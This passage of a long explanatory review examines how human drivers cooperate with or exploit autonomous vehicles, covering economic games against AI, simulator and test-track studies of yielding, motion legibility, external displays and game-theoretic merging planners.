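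This seems to contradict the result for GPT-4's cooperative agents, since GPT-5.2 also started out cooperatively and rarely defected first. The difference may be that players who exploit a partner they will meet again risk losing its cooperation, while the Chinese students expected a new partner every round. Together, the two experiments suggest that a friendly machine does better if it can also respond to what people did last time. They are less informative about how an AV should communicate, because drivers at a junction have only a few seconds and can't type messages. The nearest equivalents are creeping forward, using a lamp or sending the request message in the Changsha survey.

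People in larger groups may take little notice of which member is a machine. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) had three people and one bot play ten rounds of a public goods game, in which each member decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. The researchers varied whether they called the fourth player a human or an AI and whether it contributed always, conditionally or never. The group's behavior, not the label, predicted cooperation. Participants saw only anonymous totals, so they could not single out the AI. A driver in dense traffic might similarly respond to the general flow, but at a junction the driver can see the AV and single it out.

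### From the games to the road

Writers have sometimes applied the game results to driving with little adjustment. According to LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release on the 2021 experiments, drivers would let other people go first but refuse to do the same for self-driving cars. But none of the participants drove, and 56% of those who played Chicken with an AI gave way to it. Wang, Song and colleagues write that drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to AVs than to other people. They cite a newspaper story and the 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues, in which people predicted their own behaviour.

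The biggest difference between these games and driving is physical danger. The worst outcome in the Chicken game was to earn no bonus, so pushing ahead was the better choice for anyone who thought the AI would probably give way, and 70% of participants predicted that it would. With a realistic crash penalty, pushing ahead makes sense only for someone almost certain that the other side will yield. A driver with any real doubt would do best to give way to humans and AVs alike, and a lack of guilt towards the AV would make no difference, as in the Stag Hunt.

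However, people may exploit an AV more than these games suggest if it has a reputation for always stopping. The AI in Karpus's games cooperated only as often as people do, and participants expected no more cooperation from it than that. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicising AI as benevolent by default could make people more willing to exploit it.

Drivers also watch each other move before they commit, whereas the players in Chicken chose without seeing each other's moves. An AV that has visibly braked for someone who does not have the right of way puts that person in the position of the second player in the Trust game, who can safely take advantage of the AV because it has already cooperated. Karpus and colleagues found by far their largest effect in that position, so an AV may invite more exploitation by yielding early and obviously than by waiting a little longer to show whether it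 will yield.

The researchers who worked with Japanese participants use a different road example, in which two cars meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. Both can pass if both slow down. The researchers treat this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two drivers who push on merely have to brake and wait. That is reasonable at walking pace, but at higher speeds the two drivers would probably collide, and the game becomes Chicken. Drivers might therefore behave more or less selfishly on the same stretch of road depending on how fast they arrive.

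*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023) came closer to real driving. Volunteers steered small robotic cars over the internet, heading towards each other on a single-lane road where one had to swerve. The researchers found that automatic safety systems in the cars could weaken the normal give and take between drivers. This is probably because drivers have less need to reach an understanding when the car will avoid a crash anyway. The experiment had no risk of injury, and both drivers were people, so the result concerns driver assistance more than AVs.

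The games also had no equivalent of traffic law. Neither player had a better claim to the 100 points, but at a four-way stop one car has the right to go next, and a driver who takes an AV's turn commits an offence in front of its cameras. This should restrain some people, but perhaps not many, given how often drivers in Limburg broke a priority rule with each other.

Nobody watched the players either, whereas a driver often has passengers, and other road users can see who pushed in. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (2023) describes experiments in which people could show others that they were trustworthy by cooperating with bots or punishing bots that didn't cooperate. Rahwan, one of the researchers, found this surprising because a bot has no use for the money. A driver might likewise let an AV go first because their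 children are in the back seat. An audience can also have the opposite effect if the driver's friends think cutting off an AV is funny.

The self-driving car that Karpus and colleagues asked their readers to imagine had no passengers. Experiments in which the machine had a human beneficiary have had mixed results, so we don't know how much a visible passenger would protect an AV. Researchers could find out from road data, because driverless taxis travel empty between fares for part of the day. If guilt about other people matters, drivers should push in front of empty taxis more often than occupied ones, at least in daylight, when they can see inside.

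### From AVs to other AI agents

Some researchers hope to use experience with AVs to anticipate how people will get on with other AI agents, meaning software that pursues goals and acts with little supervision. Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) make the most explicit comparison in *Relational Archetypes*. They extend to software an idea from Liu's 2024 article about traffic, *Machines meet humans on the social road*. Liu argues that both explicit signals and implicit ones, such as body language, govern encounters between road users, and that some of these encounters involve anger, aggression or revenge.

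They start from four ways people and AVs can interact: cooperation, assistance, competition and confrontation. They combine these with an existing classification of how people use generative AI and arrive at six types of relationship.

| Type | Example of an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Passive | Filters a person's notifications in the background |
| Deterministic | Makes email backups on a fixed schedule |
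| Assistive | Summarises meetings |
| Cooperative | Analyses data under an expert's guidance |
| Competitive | Writes code that junior developers would otherwise write |
| Confrontational | Deletes online comments against their writers' wishes |

One system can fall under several types at once. An AV assists its passenger while competing with taxi drivers for work, and a research agent may both assist scientists and compete with them. AI agents also affect many people who never chose to use them, such as those who share a road with an AV.

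Lorente and colleagues present no data, and say that AV research could inform work on AI agents "if the parallelism holds". Their idea of competition also differs from a standoff over who goes first. A coding agent that takes over a junior developer's work is a rival in the labour market, and the developer gains nothing by refusing to give way. Their six types do not include exploitation of a cooperative machine, which is the main finding of the games. They do observe that designers have made AVs cautious because the cars cannot fully understand human situations, and suggest that the comparison could help set design goals for other agents. Whether excessive caution causes the same trouble outside traffic has not been tested.

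*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) groups road safety with financial crashes, auctions and misinformation as problems that depend on interactions among many people and machines. It argues that even simple programs can have unintended effects when they are numerous and interdependent. This justifies studying these systems side by side, but it does not establish that a result from one holds in another.

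The games provide direct evidence about AI agents, since Karpus's participants played against an unspecified AI and those in the experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 played against chatbots. Applying the results to cars requires more assumptions, about speed, danger and law, than applying them to software that bargains over money. Wang, Song and colleagues mention Pactum's agents, which negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart. A supplier facing such an agent has money at stake, runs no physical risk and may feel little guilt about taking advantage of a generous offer. But unlike most of the people in these experiments, the supplier probably hopes to do business with Walmart again.

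## A virtual intersection with cars that yield, refuse or respond

Drivers at a junction, unlike players in the game of chicken, can watch each other brake or speed up, and most adjust as they go. In contingent driving, a driver goes or yields depending on what the other driver has just done. Yang and colleagues at Cornell University tested whether people find an AV easier to deal with when it drives this way than when it follows a fixed policy. Their interviews with 50 New York drivers about yielding took place at the end of the experiment.

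### Four layouts and three kinds of car

Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through a junction without traffic lights, which an AV was also approaching. From 27 possible combinations of approach and turn, the researchers picked the four that caused the most conflicts in pilot tests. In three, the cars met at right angles, and either both went straight, both turned left, or the car on the left went straight while the one on the right turned left. In the fourth, the cars came from opposite directions and both turned left.

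Participants might resent an AV that went first out of turn, so the researchers balanced the right of way. In the right-angle layouts, half the participants always came from the right and had priority, while the other half always came from the left, so the AV had priority. In the fourth layout, neither car had clear priority. The AV matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both cars arrived at about the same time.

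Both roads had yield signs. A New York driver at a yield sign must slow down, stop if necessary and give way, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1142*. When both drivers have a yield sign, both must give way, so the signs alone do not determine who goes first. Yang and colleagues applied the usual rule for ties, which gives priority to the car on the right.

After matching speeds, the never-yield car drove straight through. The always-yield car slowed, rolled at a low, constant speed to the edge of the junction, and then drove through without stopping to let the participant pass. In the follow-up study *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues explain that each car's own position alone determined when it slowed and when it went.

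The contingent car took the participant's movement into account:

1. As it approached, it predicted which of the two cars would cross first.
2. It consulted a neural network that had learned from recorded encounters between human drivers, and whose answer depended on what both cars were doing.
3. If the network judged that it should not cross yet, the car kept slowing down and consulted the network again.
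4. Once the network judged that it could cross, the car drove through.

The recordings came from an earlier experiment with 85 pairs of people, 43 in New York and 42 in Haifa, Israel, which DiPirro, Sandhaus and colleagues describe in *Characterizing Cultural Differences in Naturalistic Driving Interactions*. Partners sat side by side but did not know they were driving in the same virtual world. In one layout, the New Yorkers accelerated faster and braked for longer than the Israelis, although few of the differences between the groups were statistically significant. Yang and colleagues do not specify whether the network learned from both groups, so some of the car's behavior may come from the Israeli drivers.

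### Which car drivers preferred

Of the 56 people who started the experiment, six stopped because of motion sickness. The other 50 each made 12 drives, one for every combination of layout and car, in random order. They knew they would meet AVs, but all the AVs looked the same. After each drive, they rated how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt on five-point scales. The researchers left out 56 drives in which the participant had not noticed the AV and analysed the other 544.

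| | Contingent compared with always-yield | Contingent compared with never-yield | Never-yield compared with always-yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.39 lower | 0.02 higher (not significant) | 0.41 lower |
| Relaxation | 0.55 higher | 0.90 higher | 0.35 lower |
| Stress | 0.49 lower | 0.78 lower | 0.29 higher |

Participants hesitated most with the always-yield car and felt most stressed with the never-yield car. They found the contingent car the least stressful and the most relaxing. Yang and colleagues had expected it to cause less hesitation than both of the others, but participants hesitated no less with it than with the never-yield car.

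After accounting for the other factors in the statistical model, the type of car explained about 18% of the remaining variation in relaxation and 15% in stress. Yang and colleagues call these effects medium to large. The type of car explained only 2.5% of the remaining variation in hesitance, and this effect depended on the layout and on who had the right of way.

Participants found the contingent car more relaxing than the always-yield car, even though they had to wait for it more often. In the drives that Broaddus and colleagues list, added up across layouts, the human crossed first in 151 of 199 drives with the always-yield car (76%), 116 of 200 with the contingent car (58%) and 10 of 195 with the never-yield car (5%).

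The never-yield car was clear, but of the 34 participants who commented on it, 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. One said its firmness meant there was "not a lot of mental power needed". New Yorkers also found it realistic. One participant, who reached the junction first but saw the car go through anyway, felt very stressed and gave it 10 out of 10 for resembling real traffic. On average, the never-yield car scored 7.4 for realism, compared with 7.3 for the always-yield car and 8.3 for the contingent car.

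Yang and colleagues credit the contingent car's success to its responsive and familiar driving. They did not test a car that responded in an unfamiliar way, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of responsiveness and familiarity. They also did not test a car that yielded by braking early and stopping well short of the junction. Such a car might have been as relaxing as the contingent one, so the results are evidence only against the way of yielding they tested, not against yielding in general.

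They also argue that the industry should replace hand-engineered driving software with end-to-end systems, which learn the whole task from data. Their contingent car is weak evidence for this because it was mostly hand-engineered. Its neural network decided only whether to go, and a standard formula, also used in adaptive cruise control, set the car's speed.

### Why slow, steady yielding looked pushy

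Twelve participants commented on the always-yield car, and several could not tell what it would do. One said, "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not," and waited until the car went. Another was not afraid of it, because it was slow, but could not tell whether it would stop or slowly cross. A third called it "pushy aggressive" because it reminded them of drivers who inch forward to hurry others through a junction.

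A car moving at a constant speed doesn't give other drivers the cue they seem to read best, a change in speed. In *Modeling Social Situation Awareness in Driving Interactions*, Alalouf Klein, Sandhaus and colleagues (2024) questioned the pairs of human drivers after each encounter. They report that 90% were correct and in agreement about how the other car's speed had changed, but only 22% about who had the right of way. Drivers can infer that a braking car will yield and that an accelerating one won't. If the always-yield car rolled at two metres per second, it would take ten seconds to cover the last 20 metres, and its movement during that time wouldn't show whether it was going to yield.

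Some participants suspected that the car might not wait, and it did drive through if they were still waiting when it reached the junction, which happened in 48 of 199 drives. Unlike Google's creeping car, it did not adjust to the other driver's response, and its slow advance made it hard to tell what it would do.

Broaddus and colleagues found signs of this confusion in how participants drove. According to their model, when the cars came from opposite directions, participants started to accelerate in front of the always-yield car, then braked and waited, and accelerated again once that car had gone. This pattern comes from only 13 drives, and the AV went first in all of them, so it does not describe the typical encounter.

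One participant compared the always-yield car to Waymos they had met at San Francisco's hilly junctions, where both cars "stopped and stared at each other for up to 30 seconds". The participant usually ended up going first. Like the Google car that got stuck in 2009, an AV can yield without making it clear that the other driver should go.

### The driver's manual and the rule people use

In the interviews, 92% of participants named order of arrival and 8% named the rule of yielding to the right. The majority's answer is consistent with a rule card from NHTSA, which puts order of arrival first and uses the right-hand rule only to break ties. The question was about traffic in general, so some participants may have known the tie-break without thinking to mention it.

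Participants were more clearly mistaken in believing that a car going straight has priority over one turning left. Drivers turning left in New York must yield to oncoming cars that are going straight or turning right, according to the state's summary of the rules. Participants seem to have extended this rule to cars coming from the side, where it does not apply.

An AV programmed only from the driver's manual could get into trouble over this. Suppose it comes from the right and is turning left, while a human driver comes from the left and is going straight. The AV has priority and starts to turn, but the human also expects to go first, so the two conflict. If they swap places, the AV waits for the human to turn left while the human waits for the AV to go straight, and neither moves. The AV follows the law in both cases.

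Participants' behavior with the contingent car partly matched what they said. When they came from the left and went straight, they crossed before a left-turning AV in 17 of 25 drives, but before an AV going straight in only 7 of 25. The AV had the right of way in both layouts. Participants may have taken priority because the AV was turning, or just because turning cars are slower.

If participants had acted on the same belief, those who came from the right and turned left would have waited for an AV going straight. Yet they went first in 17 of 25 drives, almost as often as those who came from the right and went straight (19 of 25). The mistaken belief may therefore affect behaviour less than the interviews suggest. However, the contingent car's behaviour also affected who went first, so these results do not reflect the participants' choices alone.

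When both cars went straight, the car from the right usually went first, as the manual requires. Participants went first in 19 of 25 drives when they came from the right and in 7 of 25 when they came from the left. Geometry may help explain this. In countries that drive on the right, a car from the right reaches the spot where the paths cross as soon as it enters the junction, while a car from the left has to cross another lane first. Drivers could therefore act as the rule requires without thinking about it.

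An AV still needs the written rule, because it determines what the car may lawfully do and who is likely to be at fault in a crash. But the rule is a poor predictor of what the other driver believes, so an AV should check whether the other car is slowing down before taking its right of way.

### What the driving data add

The ratings in the 2025 paper are all self-reports. The simulator also recorded how participants steered, braked and moved their heads and hands. Yang and colleagues released these recordings and promised to analyse them separately. The follow-up by Broaddus and colleagues, which appeared in June 2026, analyses part of them.

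The researchers fitted formulas that use both cars' positions over the previous three seconds to predict how hard a participant will accelerate or brake, allowing half a second for the participant to react. In 19 of the 31 groups of drives with enough data, the formulas show the expected sequence, in which the participant brakes as the AV comes near, waits, and accelerates once the way is clear. When the two cars approached at right angles, both turned left and the AV went first, participants braked for the always-yield and contingent cars but accelerated behind the never-yield car because it was soon out of the way.

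The formulas may not predict individual drivers well. Inputs run from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration, so a formula that always predicted 0 would have a mean squared error of at most 1. Broaddus and colleagues stress that every formula's error was below 1, when the worst possible is 4, but this doesn't show that the formulas do better than always predicting 0. They also compare the cars by examining selected layouts, without statistically testing the differences.

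The case for contingent driving rests mainly on how New Yorkers, whose average age was 27, said they felt in a simulator. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people may decide differently when a mistake has real consequences. In *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, Shirado et al. (2025) had people play a driving version of the game of chicken in real and virtual settings and found that realism strengthened reciprocity between players. A virtual intersection may therefore understate how cooperatively people would drive around a responsive car.

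### Could drivers learn to exploit the contingent car?

The experiment was not designed to answer this question. Each participant met the contingent car four times, once in each layout, mixed in with eight drives involving other AVs that looked identical, so they had little chance to learn how it behaved. Everyone received $15, so they gained nothing by hurrying.

The contingent car let participants go first 58% of the time, too seldom to make pushing ahead worth the risk when a crash would be serious. But that average includes participants who slowed down and let the car go. Someone trying to exploit the car would keep coming, and it probably yields to such drivers much more often, because it learned from people, and few people drive into the path of a car that isn't braking. However, it learned from encounters in which nobody was trying to exploit a machine, so it may handle deliberate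 pushing badly.

Researchers could test this by giving the contingent car a distinctive colour, having the same drivers meet it dozens of times over several days, and rewarding them for saving time. If the drivers learned to exploit it, they would increasingly hold their speed when the AV had the right of way. As a smaller test, researchers could already use the published recordings to check whether participants went first more often in their fourth encounter with the contingent car than in their first.

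## Showing intent on narrow roads

Cars parked on both sides of a street can leave a gap wide enough for only one vehicle. When two drivers reach the bottleneck from opposite ends at the same time, neither is on the other's right and German law gives neither priority, as Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021) point out in *The Matter of How and When*, so one has to hold back. Researchers use bottlenecks to test how an AV can show its intention, because drivers there can rely on little except each other's behaviour.

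Human drivers settle who goes first mostly by how they move. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* (2022), an analysis of 100 filmed encounters in Germany, found that the driver who went first tended to hold a steady speed, while the other braked and moved to the side of the road. An AV can copy both habits without breaking any law.

### Putting a number on legibility

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave legibility a mathematical definition. Someone watching a robot assigns a probability to each goal it might have, and revises those probabilities as it moves. Legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with early moments counting for more:

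*L* = ∫ *P*(*G* | *x*₀…*x*ₜ) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *G* is the true goal, *x*₀…*x*ₜ is the movement up to time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is a weight that shrinks as time passes, such as the time remaining. The movement would score 1 if an observer were certain of the true goal from the start.

At a bottleneck, an AV can either yield or go first. Suppose it is going to yield, the oncoming driver initially thinks both are equally likely, and 60% of cars that are going to yield brake early, compared with 10% of cars that are going to go first. When the driver sees the AV brake early, the odds that it will yield rise from 1:1 to 6:1, or 86%. If half of yielding cars also move towards the kerb, and only 2% of the others do, seeing the AV do this too multiplies the odds by 25, to 150:1, or over 99%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two cues are independent among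 cars with the same intention.

An AV that delays braking misleads the driver. Most cars that hold their speed and position go first, so the driver's belief that the AV will yield falls to 31% and then to 18%. The table follows both versions over four seconds and assumes that the late-braking AV brakes hard and pulls over in the last second.

| Time | Weight | Belief if the AV brakes at once, then moves aside | Belief if the AV leaves both to the last second |
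|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 | 86% | 31% |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 99% | 18% |
| 3 seconds | 2 | 99% | 18% |
| 4 seconds | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| Legibility | | 0.94 | 0.31 |

Both cars yield, and both eventually leave the driver almost certain that they will. But a driver facing the car that yields late has probably braked by then, so that car and the driver's both lose time. The always-yield car in the New York experiment had a similar fault, since its steady crawl gave almost no new evidence that it would yield.

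A movement is predictable, by contrast, if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to reach its goal efficiently. People would therefore expect a robot arm reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles to go straight to it. Swinging out to the right first is less efficient but reveals the choice sooner. Similarly, a driver who knew that an AV was going to yield might expect it to stay in the middle of its lane and stop at the parked cars. Moving to the kerb early is a small detour that is useful only because the driver doesn't know the AV is going to yield.

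Exaggerating a movement makes its intent clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that people were better at inferring a robot's goal when it departed somewhat from the expected path, but became less confident when it departed too far. An AV that swung to the kerb a hundred metres before the gap might appear to be parking.

### Braking and moving aside

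In *Communication via motion*, Rettenmaier, Dinkel and Bengler (2021) used a driving simulator to test how 34 drivers responded to an AV approaching a bottleneck in nine ways. The AV held its speed, braked in one step or braked in two, and it stayed in line or made one of two sideways shifts, called "close" and "distant". It moved towards the edge of the road to yield and towards the centre to claim the gap. When it shifted sideways, drivers got through faster, had fewer crashes and rated its communication more highly.

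It is hard to judge the speed of a car coming straight at you. If a car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres away, travelling at 30 km/h, brakes at two metres per second squared, after one second it is a metre further away than if it had not braked, and its image is only about 0.04 degrees narrower. If it also moves sideways by one metre for every ten it travels, as the AV did in Rettenmaier and Bengler's experiment, its image shifts by about 0.8 degrees in that second, a change some twenty times as large.

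*Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people interpret the same movements differently when they think a human is driving. Forty drivers each met 32 oncoming cars in a simulator in Leeds. Software controlled every car, but a message before each encounter said that the car was either automated or driven by an experimenter in a second simulator behind a curtain. The experimenter pressed the pedals to make convincing noises.

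The label made no significant difference to how safe drivers felt, how well they understood the other car, or how much they trusted it. When the car yielded, moving aside improved all three ratings. When the car was going first, moving further towards the centre made it easier to understand but did not make drivers feel safer, which is reasonable, since the car was approaching them in the middle of the road. The reported results include only ratings, so they can't show whether anyone drove differently.

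Pedestrians and oncoming drivers can read the same sideways shift differently. Pedestrians in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (2021) found it clearer when an AV moved towards them to yield and away from them to carry on, whereas an oncoming driver reads a move away as yielding. These signals are compatible when the pedestrian is waiting on the near pavement, because the AV moves to the kerb to yield to either of them. If the pedestrian is on the other side of the street, they may take an AV's move to make room for an oncoming car as a sign that it won't stop for them.

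### Adding an arrow

An external display can show an AV's intention directly. Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler designed one for *After you?!* (2020), using a survey of 29 people. The display is on the front of the AV and shows two lines for the edges of the road and a moving arrow for the direction of the traffic that should go first. The arrow is green if the AV is yielding and orange if it is going first. In a simulator experiment with 43 drivers, those who saw the display passed through the bottleneck faster and crashed less often than those who met an AV without it.

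Rettenmaier and Bengler then compared the arrow with the sideways shift. Their 31 drivers each met an AV that used the arrow, the shift, both or neither. They met each version three times when the AV was yielding and three times when it was going first. To yield, the AV braked from 30 to 15 km/h, held that speed, and then braked to a stop. Drivers got through fastest when the AV used both signals, followed by the arrow alone, the shift alone and neither. They also found the combination easiest to understand.

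Few of these encounters ended in a crash, and none did when the AV shifted sideways. Once the AV had signalled, it never reacted to the driver, so the crashes show how well drivers understood the AV rather than how often a real one would hit someone.

After the AV signalled that it was yielding, drivers decided to go significantly sooner when it used both the shift and the arrow than when it used the shift alone. Adding the shift to the arrow did not significantly speed up their decisions. An arrow appears at once, while the shift takes more than a second to complete. This is good evidence for displays, but the drivers had just read that the experiment was about AVs communicating right of way, and they had nothing else on the road to look at.

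Li and colleagues found less benefit in Leeds. Their display was a band of cyan light below the windscreen that lit up when the AV was yielding. It made drivers feel safer and trust the AV more, but improved their understanding only when the AV did not move sideways. Drivers may have understood the sideways movement so well that the light added little. The researchers suggest that the light may have confused drivers who had already understood the movement, but if so, it is odd that it also made them feel safer.

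The AV in Munich was designed to signal as late as possible while still leaving drivers enough time to respond. Rettenmaier and Bengler estimated that a driver needs 1.34 seconds to notice a signal, decide and move a foot to the pedal, so they timed the signal to appear 1.34 seconds before the driver would have to start braking gently. This was too late for many drivers, who had already braked before the signal in 122 of 248 cases in the third round of encounters. The researchers therefore recommend signalling earlier, which would also raise the AV's legibility score.

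### On a test track

Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023) tested displays outside a simulator in *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle*. They had 24 people drive their own cars towards a gap between two parked cars on a test track. The "AV" coming the other way was a small Volkswagen with a fake sensor on its roof and a driver hidden under a car-seat costume. None of the participants suspected that someone was driving it.

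A panel on the car's grille showed either a white bar spreading outwards to signal that the car was accelerating, or two bars closing in on the centre to signal that it was slowing down. In a third of the trials, the panel was blank. Each participant encountered each version three times, usually with both cars travelling at 10 to 12 km/h.

| Display | Participant went first | Participant waited |
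|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 64 of 72 (89%) | 8 |
| Blank | 32 of 72 (44%) | 40 |
| Accelerating | 19 of 72 (26%) | 53 |

These differences are large, but the display did not cause all of them. The hidden driver also drove defensively when the display showed "slowing" and assertively when it showed "accelerating", so the experiment cannot separate the display's effect from that of the driving. The participants' explanations suggest that both mattered. Of the 70 reasons they gave for going first when the car signalled that it was slowing, 35 mentioned the display and 22 mentioned the car's speed, position or distance.

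In five trials, participants noticed that the car's driving didn't match its display, because it seemed too fast for a car that was supposed to be slowing. They felt unsure but trusted the display and went. Another participant who noticed the mismatch waited. Five trials are few, but they point to a danger, because a car that fails to brake can hit someone who trusts its display.

### When the AV changes its mind

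At the end of the Munich experiment, Rettenmaier and Bengler had the AV signal that it would yield and then drive on. The parked car was on the AV's side only, so the AV had to yield by law. Fifty metres from the gap, it showed the green arrow and moved to the edge of the road. At 30 metres it stopped detecting the oncoming car, switched to the orange arrow, moved back and drove on. All 31 drivers noticed the change, but 15 crashed.

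In the two earlier simulator experiments, a similar reversal led to crashes in 95% and 97% of cases. Rettenmaier and Bengler attribute the improvement to the arrow's change of colour. That is plausible, but the three experiments had different participants. A warning that fails half the time is also a weak safeguard. Drivers become warier after seeing this happen, even in a simulator. In *After you?!* they took longer to pass afterwards and found the display less useful, and in *Communication via motion* they trusted AVs less.

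Rettenmaier and Bengler conclude that an AV should strictly avoid changing its manoeuvre. This seems to conflict with contingent driving, which the New York drivers found the most relaxing, but switching from going first to yielding is less dangerous than the reverse. An AV that has claimed the gap can still brake if the other driver keeps coming, and it loses only time. Once it has offered the gap, it has invited the other driver into its path, so it should not withdraw the offer until that car is through or has clearly stopped.

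This also gives early signalling a greater downside than the legibility formula suggests. The formula scores an AV higher the sooner it reveals its goal, and assumes that the goal is fixed. On a real street, the AV may not yet have seen a cyclist behind the oncoming car or a van about to pull out. The earlier it offers the gap, the more often it will have to keep an offer that it would no longer make. Slowing and moving aside slightly commits the AV to less than showing a green arrow does.

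### The dispute over displays

The faster decisions in Munich support the use of displays, as do the test track results, where 23 of the 24 participants found the panel helpful. *Investigating the Effects of External Communication* (2022) adds some support from a virtual-reality experiment with 17 people, who found a display helpful when cars were deadlocked at a junction. In a second scenario, AVs used shared data to block a junction for an approaching emergency vehicle. Participants had never seen cars do this, and their confusion led to six simulated accidents. A display is probably most useful when it confirms a movement that drivers already recognise.

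One practical objection is that drivers have to understand the message. Automotive Fleet describes a project in which Ford and its partners looked for a replacement for a human driver's nod or wave. They rejected text because it would need a shared language, and symbols because people tend not to recognise them. Patterns of light avoid both problems, but someone has to explain them first, as the researchers did in Leeds and on the test track.

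Colours are no easier to use, because two designs give green opposite meanings. A green arrow on the Munich AV means that it is yielding. In *An AV-MV negotiation method based on synchronous prompt information* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a green arrow means that the AV is going first, and a red light means that it is about to stop. A driver who had learned the Munich code and then met this AV would enter the gap just as it did. Eleven of the test-track participants asked for colours, mainly red and green, but they disagreed about whether the colour should describe what the AV is doing or tell the other driver what to do. Manufacturers would need to agree on one code before any of them could safely use colour to show intent.

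Drivers also have to see the display and know who it is for. Li and colleagues point out that another vehicle can hide it, and that everyone in view receives the same message. They propose also showing the message on the other driver's dashboard, through a direct data link between the cars. Twenty-four people watched videos in which a car ahead of the AV partly blocked their view, and they rated the combination of the two displays best. The dashboard message would reach only drivers whose cars have the link, and it would not help cyclists. On a street with several AVs, each flashing its own arrow, drivers without the link would have even more trouble telling which message was for them.

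The main objection about exploitation is that drivers may take advantage of a promise to yield. If three cars are queuing behind the oncoming driver when the AV shows its green arrow, all four drivers can see it and take it as permission to go. Switching to orange after the first car would repeat the reversal that caused half of the Munich drivers to crash, but staying green would make the AV wait for the whole queue. As a partial remedy, Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues suggest turning the display off once it is settled which car goes first. The AV could then start moving out from the kerb as the first car passes, so that the second driver sees the offer end before reaching the gap.

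A display can also help an AV claim its turn. On the test track, participants waited in 53 of the 72 trials in which the panel showed "accelerating". But some went anyway to see what the AV would do. They gave this reason in 8 of 23 explanations, and were pleased when the AV waited. Twice, participants changed their minds and insisted on going first when the hidden driver was already in the gap, so she had to reverse out. Such behaviour also occurs outside test tracks. Paschalidis and Chen cite video observations by Madigan and colleagues in which road users tested real AVs about once every five hours.

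An AV can display an "accelerating" sign without accelerating, so the sign is only as convincing as the car's record of going after showing it. Drivers who learn that the car always yields can ignore the sign, much as they could ignore the car inching forward at a stop sign. Moving towards the centre of the road is harder to ignore because the car is then in the way.

By 2024, Waymo's cars, which were in daily use, could show on their roof displays that they were yielding to a pedestrian. This is easier to convey than an offer to let an oncoming driver through on a narrow street. The car has already committed to stopping when it shows the message, and drivers behind it can usually see the pedestrian and understand why it has stopped. Neither is true when the car makes an offer to an oncoming driver.

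## Merging by planning around the other driver's reaction

Suppose an AV is in a lane that ends in 200 metres, and the cars in the next lane are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with 20 metres between them. Many planners predict where each car will be over the next few seconds, assume it will go there whatever the AV does, and search for a path that stays clear of them all. A five-metre-long AV in the middle of a gap would have about 7.5 metres of space both in front and behind. If the planner requires more than that, it rejects every gap, and the AV stops at the end of the lane.

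Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. They studied robots moving through crowds. The further ahead a robot predicts where people will walk, the less certain its predictions become, until people's possible positions fill all the free space and the robot stands still. Soni and Fox apply the term to vehicles that people exploit, but the original problem arises even when nobody exploits the robot.

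Even a perfect forecast of where people would go without the robot leaves it no way through if they are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder. People get through crowds because others make room for them, so Trautman and Krause had the robot predict everyone's movements together with its own, assuming that each would adjust to the others.

Drivers make room for merging cars, and in some places the law requires it. Where a lane ends, German traffic regulations require drivers in the continuing lane to let cars in one at a time. At motorway entrances, letting people in is a custom that varies by country. But a planner that assumes the driver behind will hold a steady speed cannot account for a gap that will open only once the AV starts to move over. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, describe the resulting driving as physically safe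 but defensive and opaque.

### Choosing an action for the reaction it will get

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the AV predict how a driver would react to each of its possible actions and choose the action with the best result for itself. The method starts with a reward function, a formula that scores a few seconds of driving by how well it serves the driver's aims:

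*R*ₕ = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*₅*φ*₅

Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), lists five features (*φ*): distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed, direction of travel and closeness to the other car. The weight (*w*) on each feature is how much that feature matters to the driver.

To find the weights, Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator among AVs that followed fixed routes. She assumed that the probability of a manoeuvre is proportional to exp(*R*ₕ), so a manoeuvre worth one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. She then searched for the weights that made the recorded driving most probable. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers the reward from behaviour.

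Let *a* be the AV's plan for the next few seconds and *h* the human's. The AV predicts the human's best response to each plan, then picks the plan that gives it the highest reward after that response:

*ĥ*(*a*) = the *h* that maximises *R*ₕ(*a*, *h*)

*â* = the *a* that maximises *R*ₐ(*a*, *ĥ*(*a*))

This is a leader-follower game, in which one side acts first and the other responds as best it can. Real drivers also try to influence the AV, but solving a game that includes this takes too long, and Sadigh argues that people don't solve such games in everyday driving. Her AV therefore assumes that the human treats the AV's plan as fixed. It carries out only the first step of the plan and then recalculates, so it can quickly correct a bad prediction.

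The difference from a moving-obstacle planner is a single term in the mathematics. To improve a plan, the software works out how its reward would change if it altered the plan slightly:

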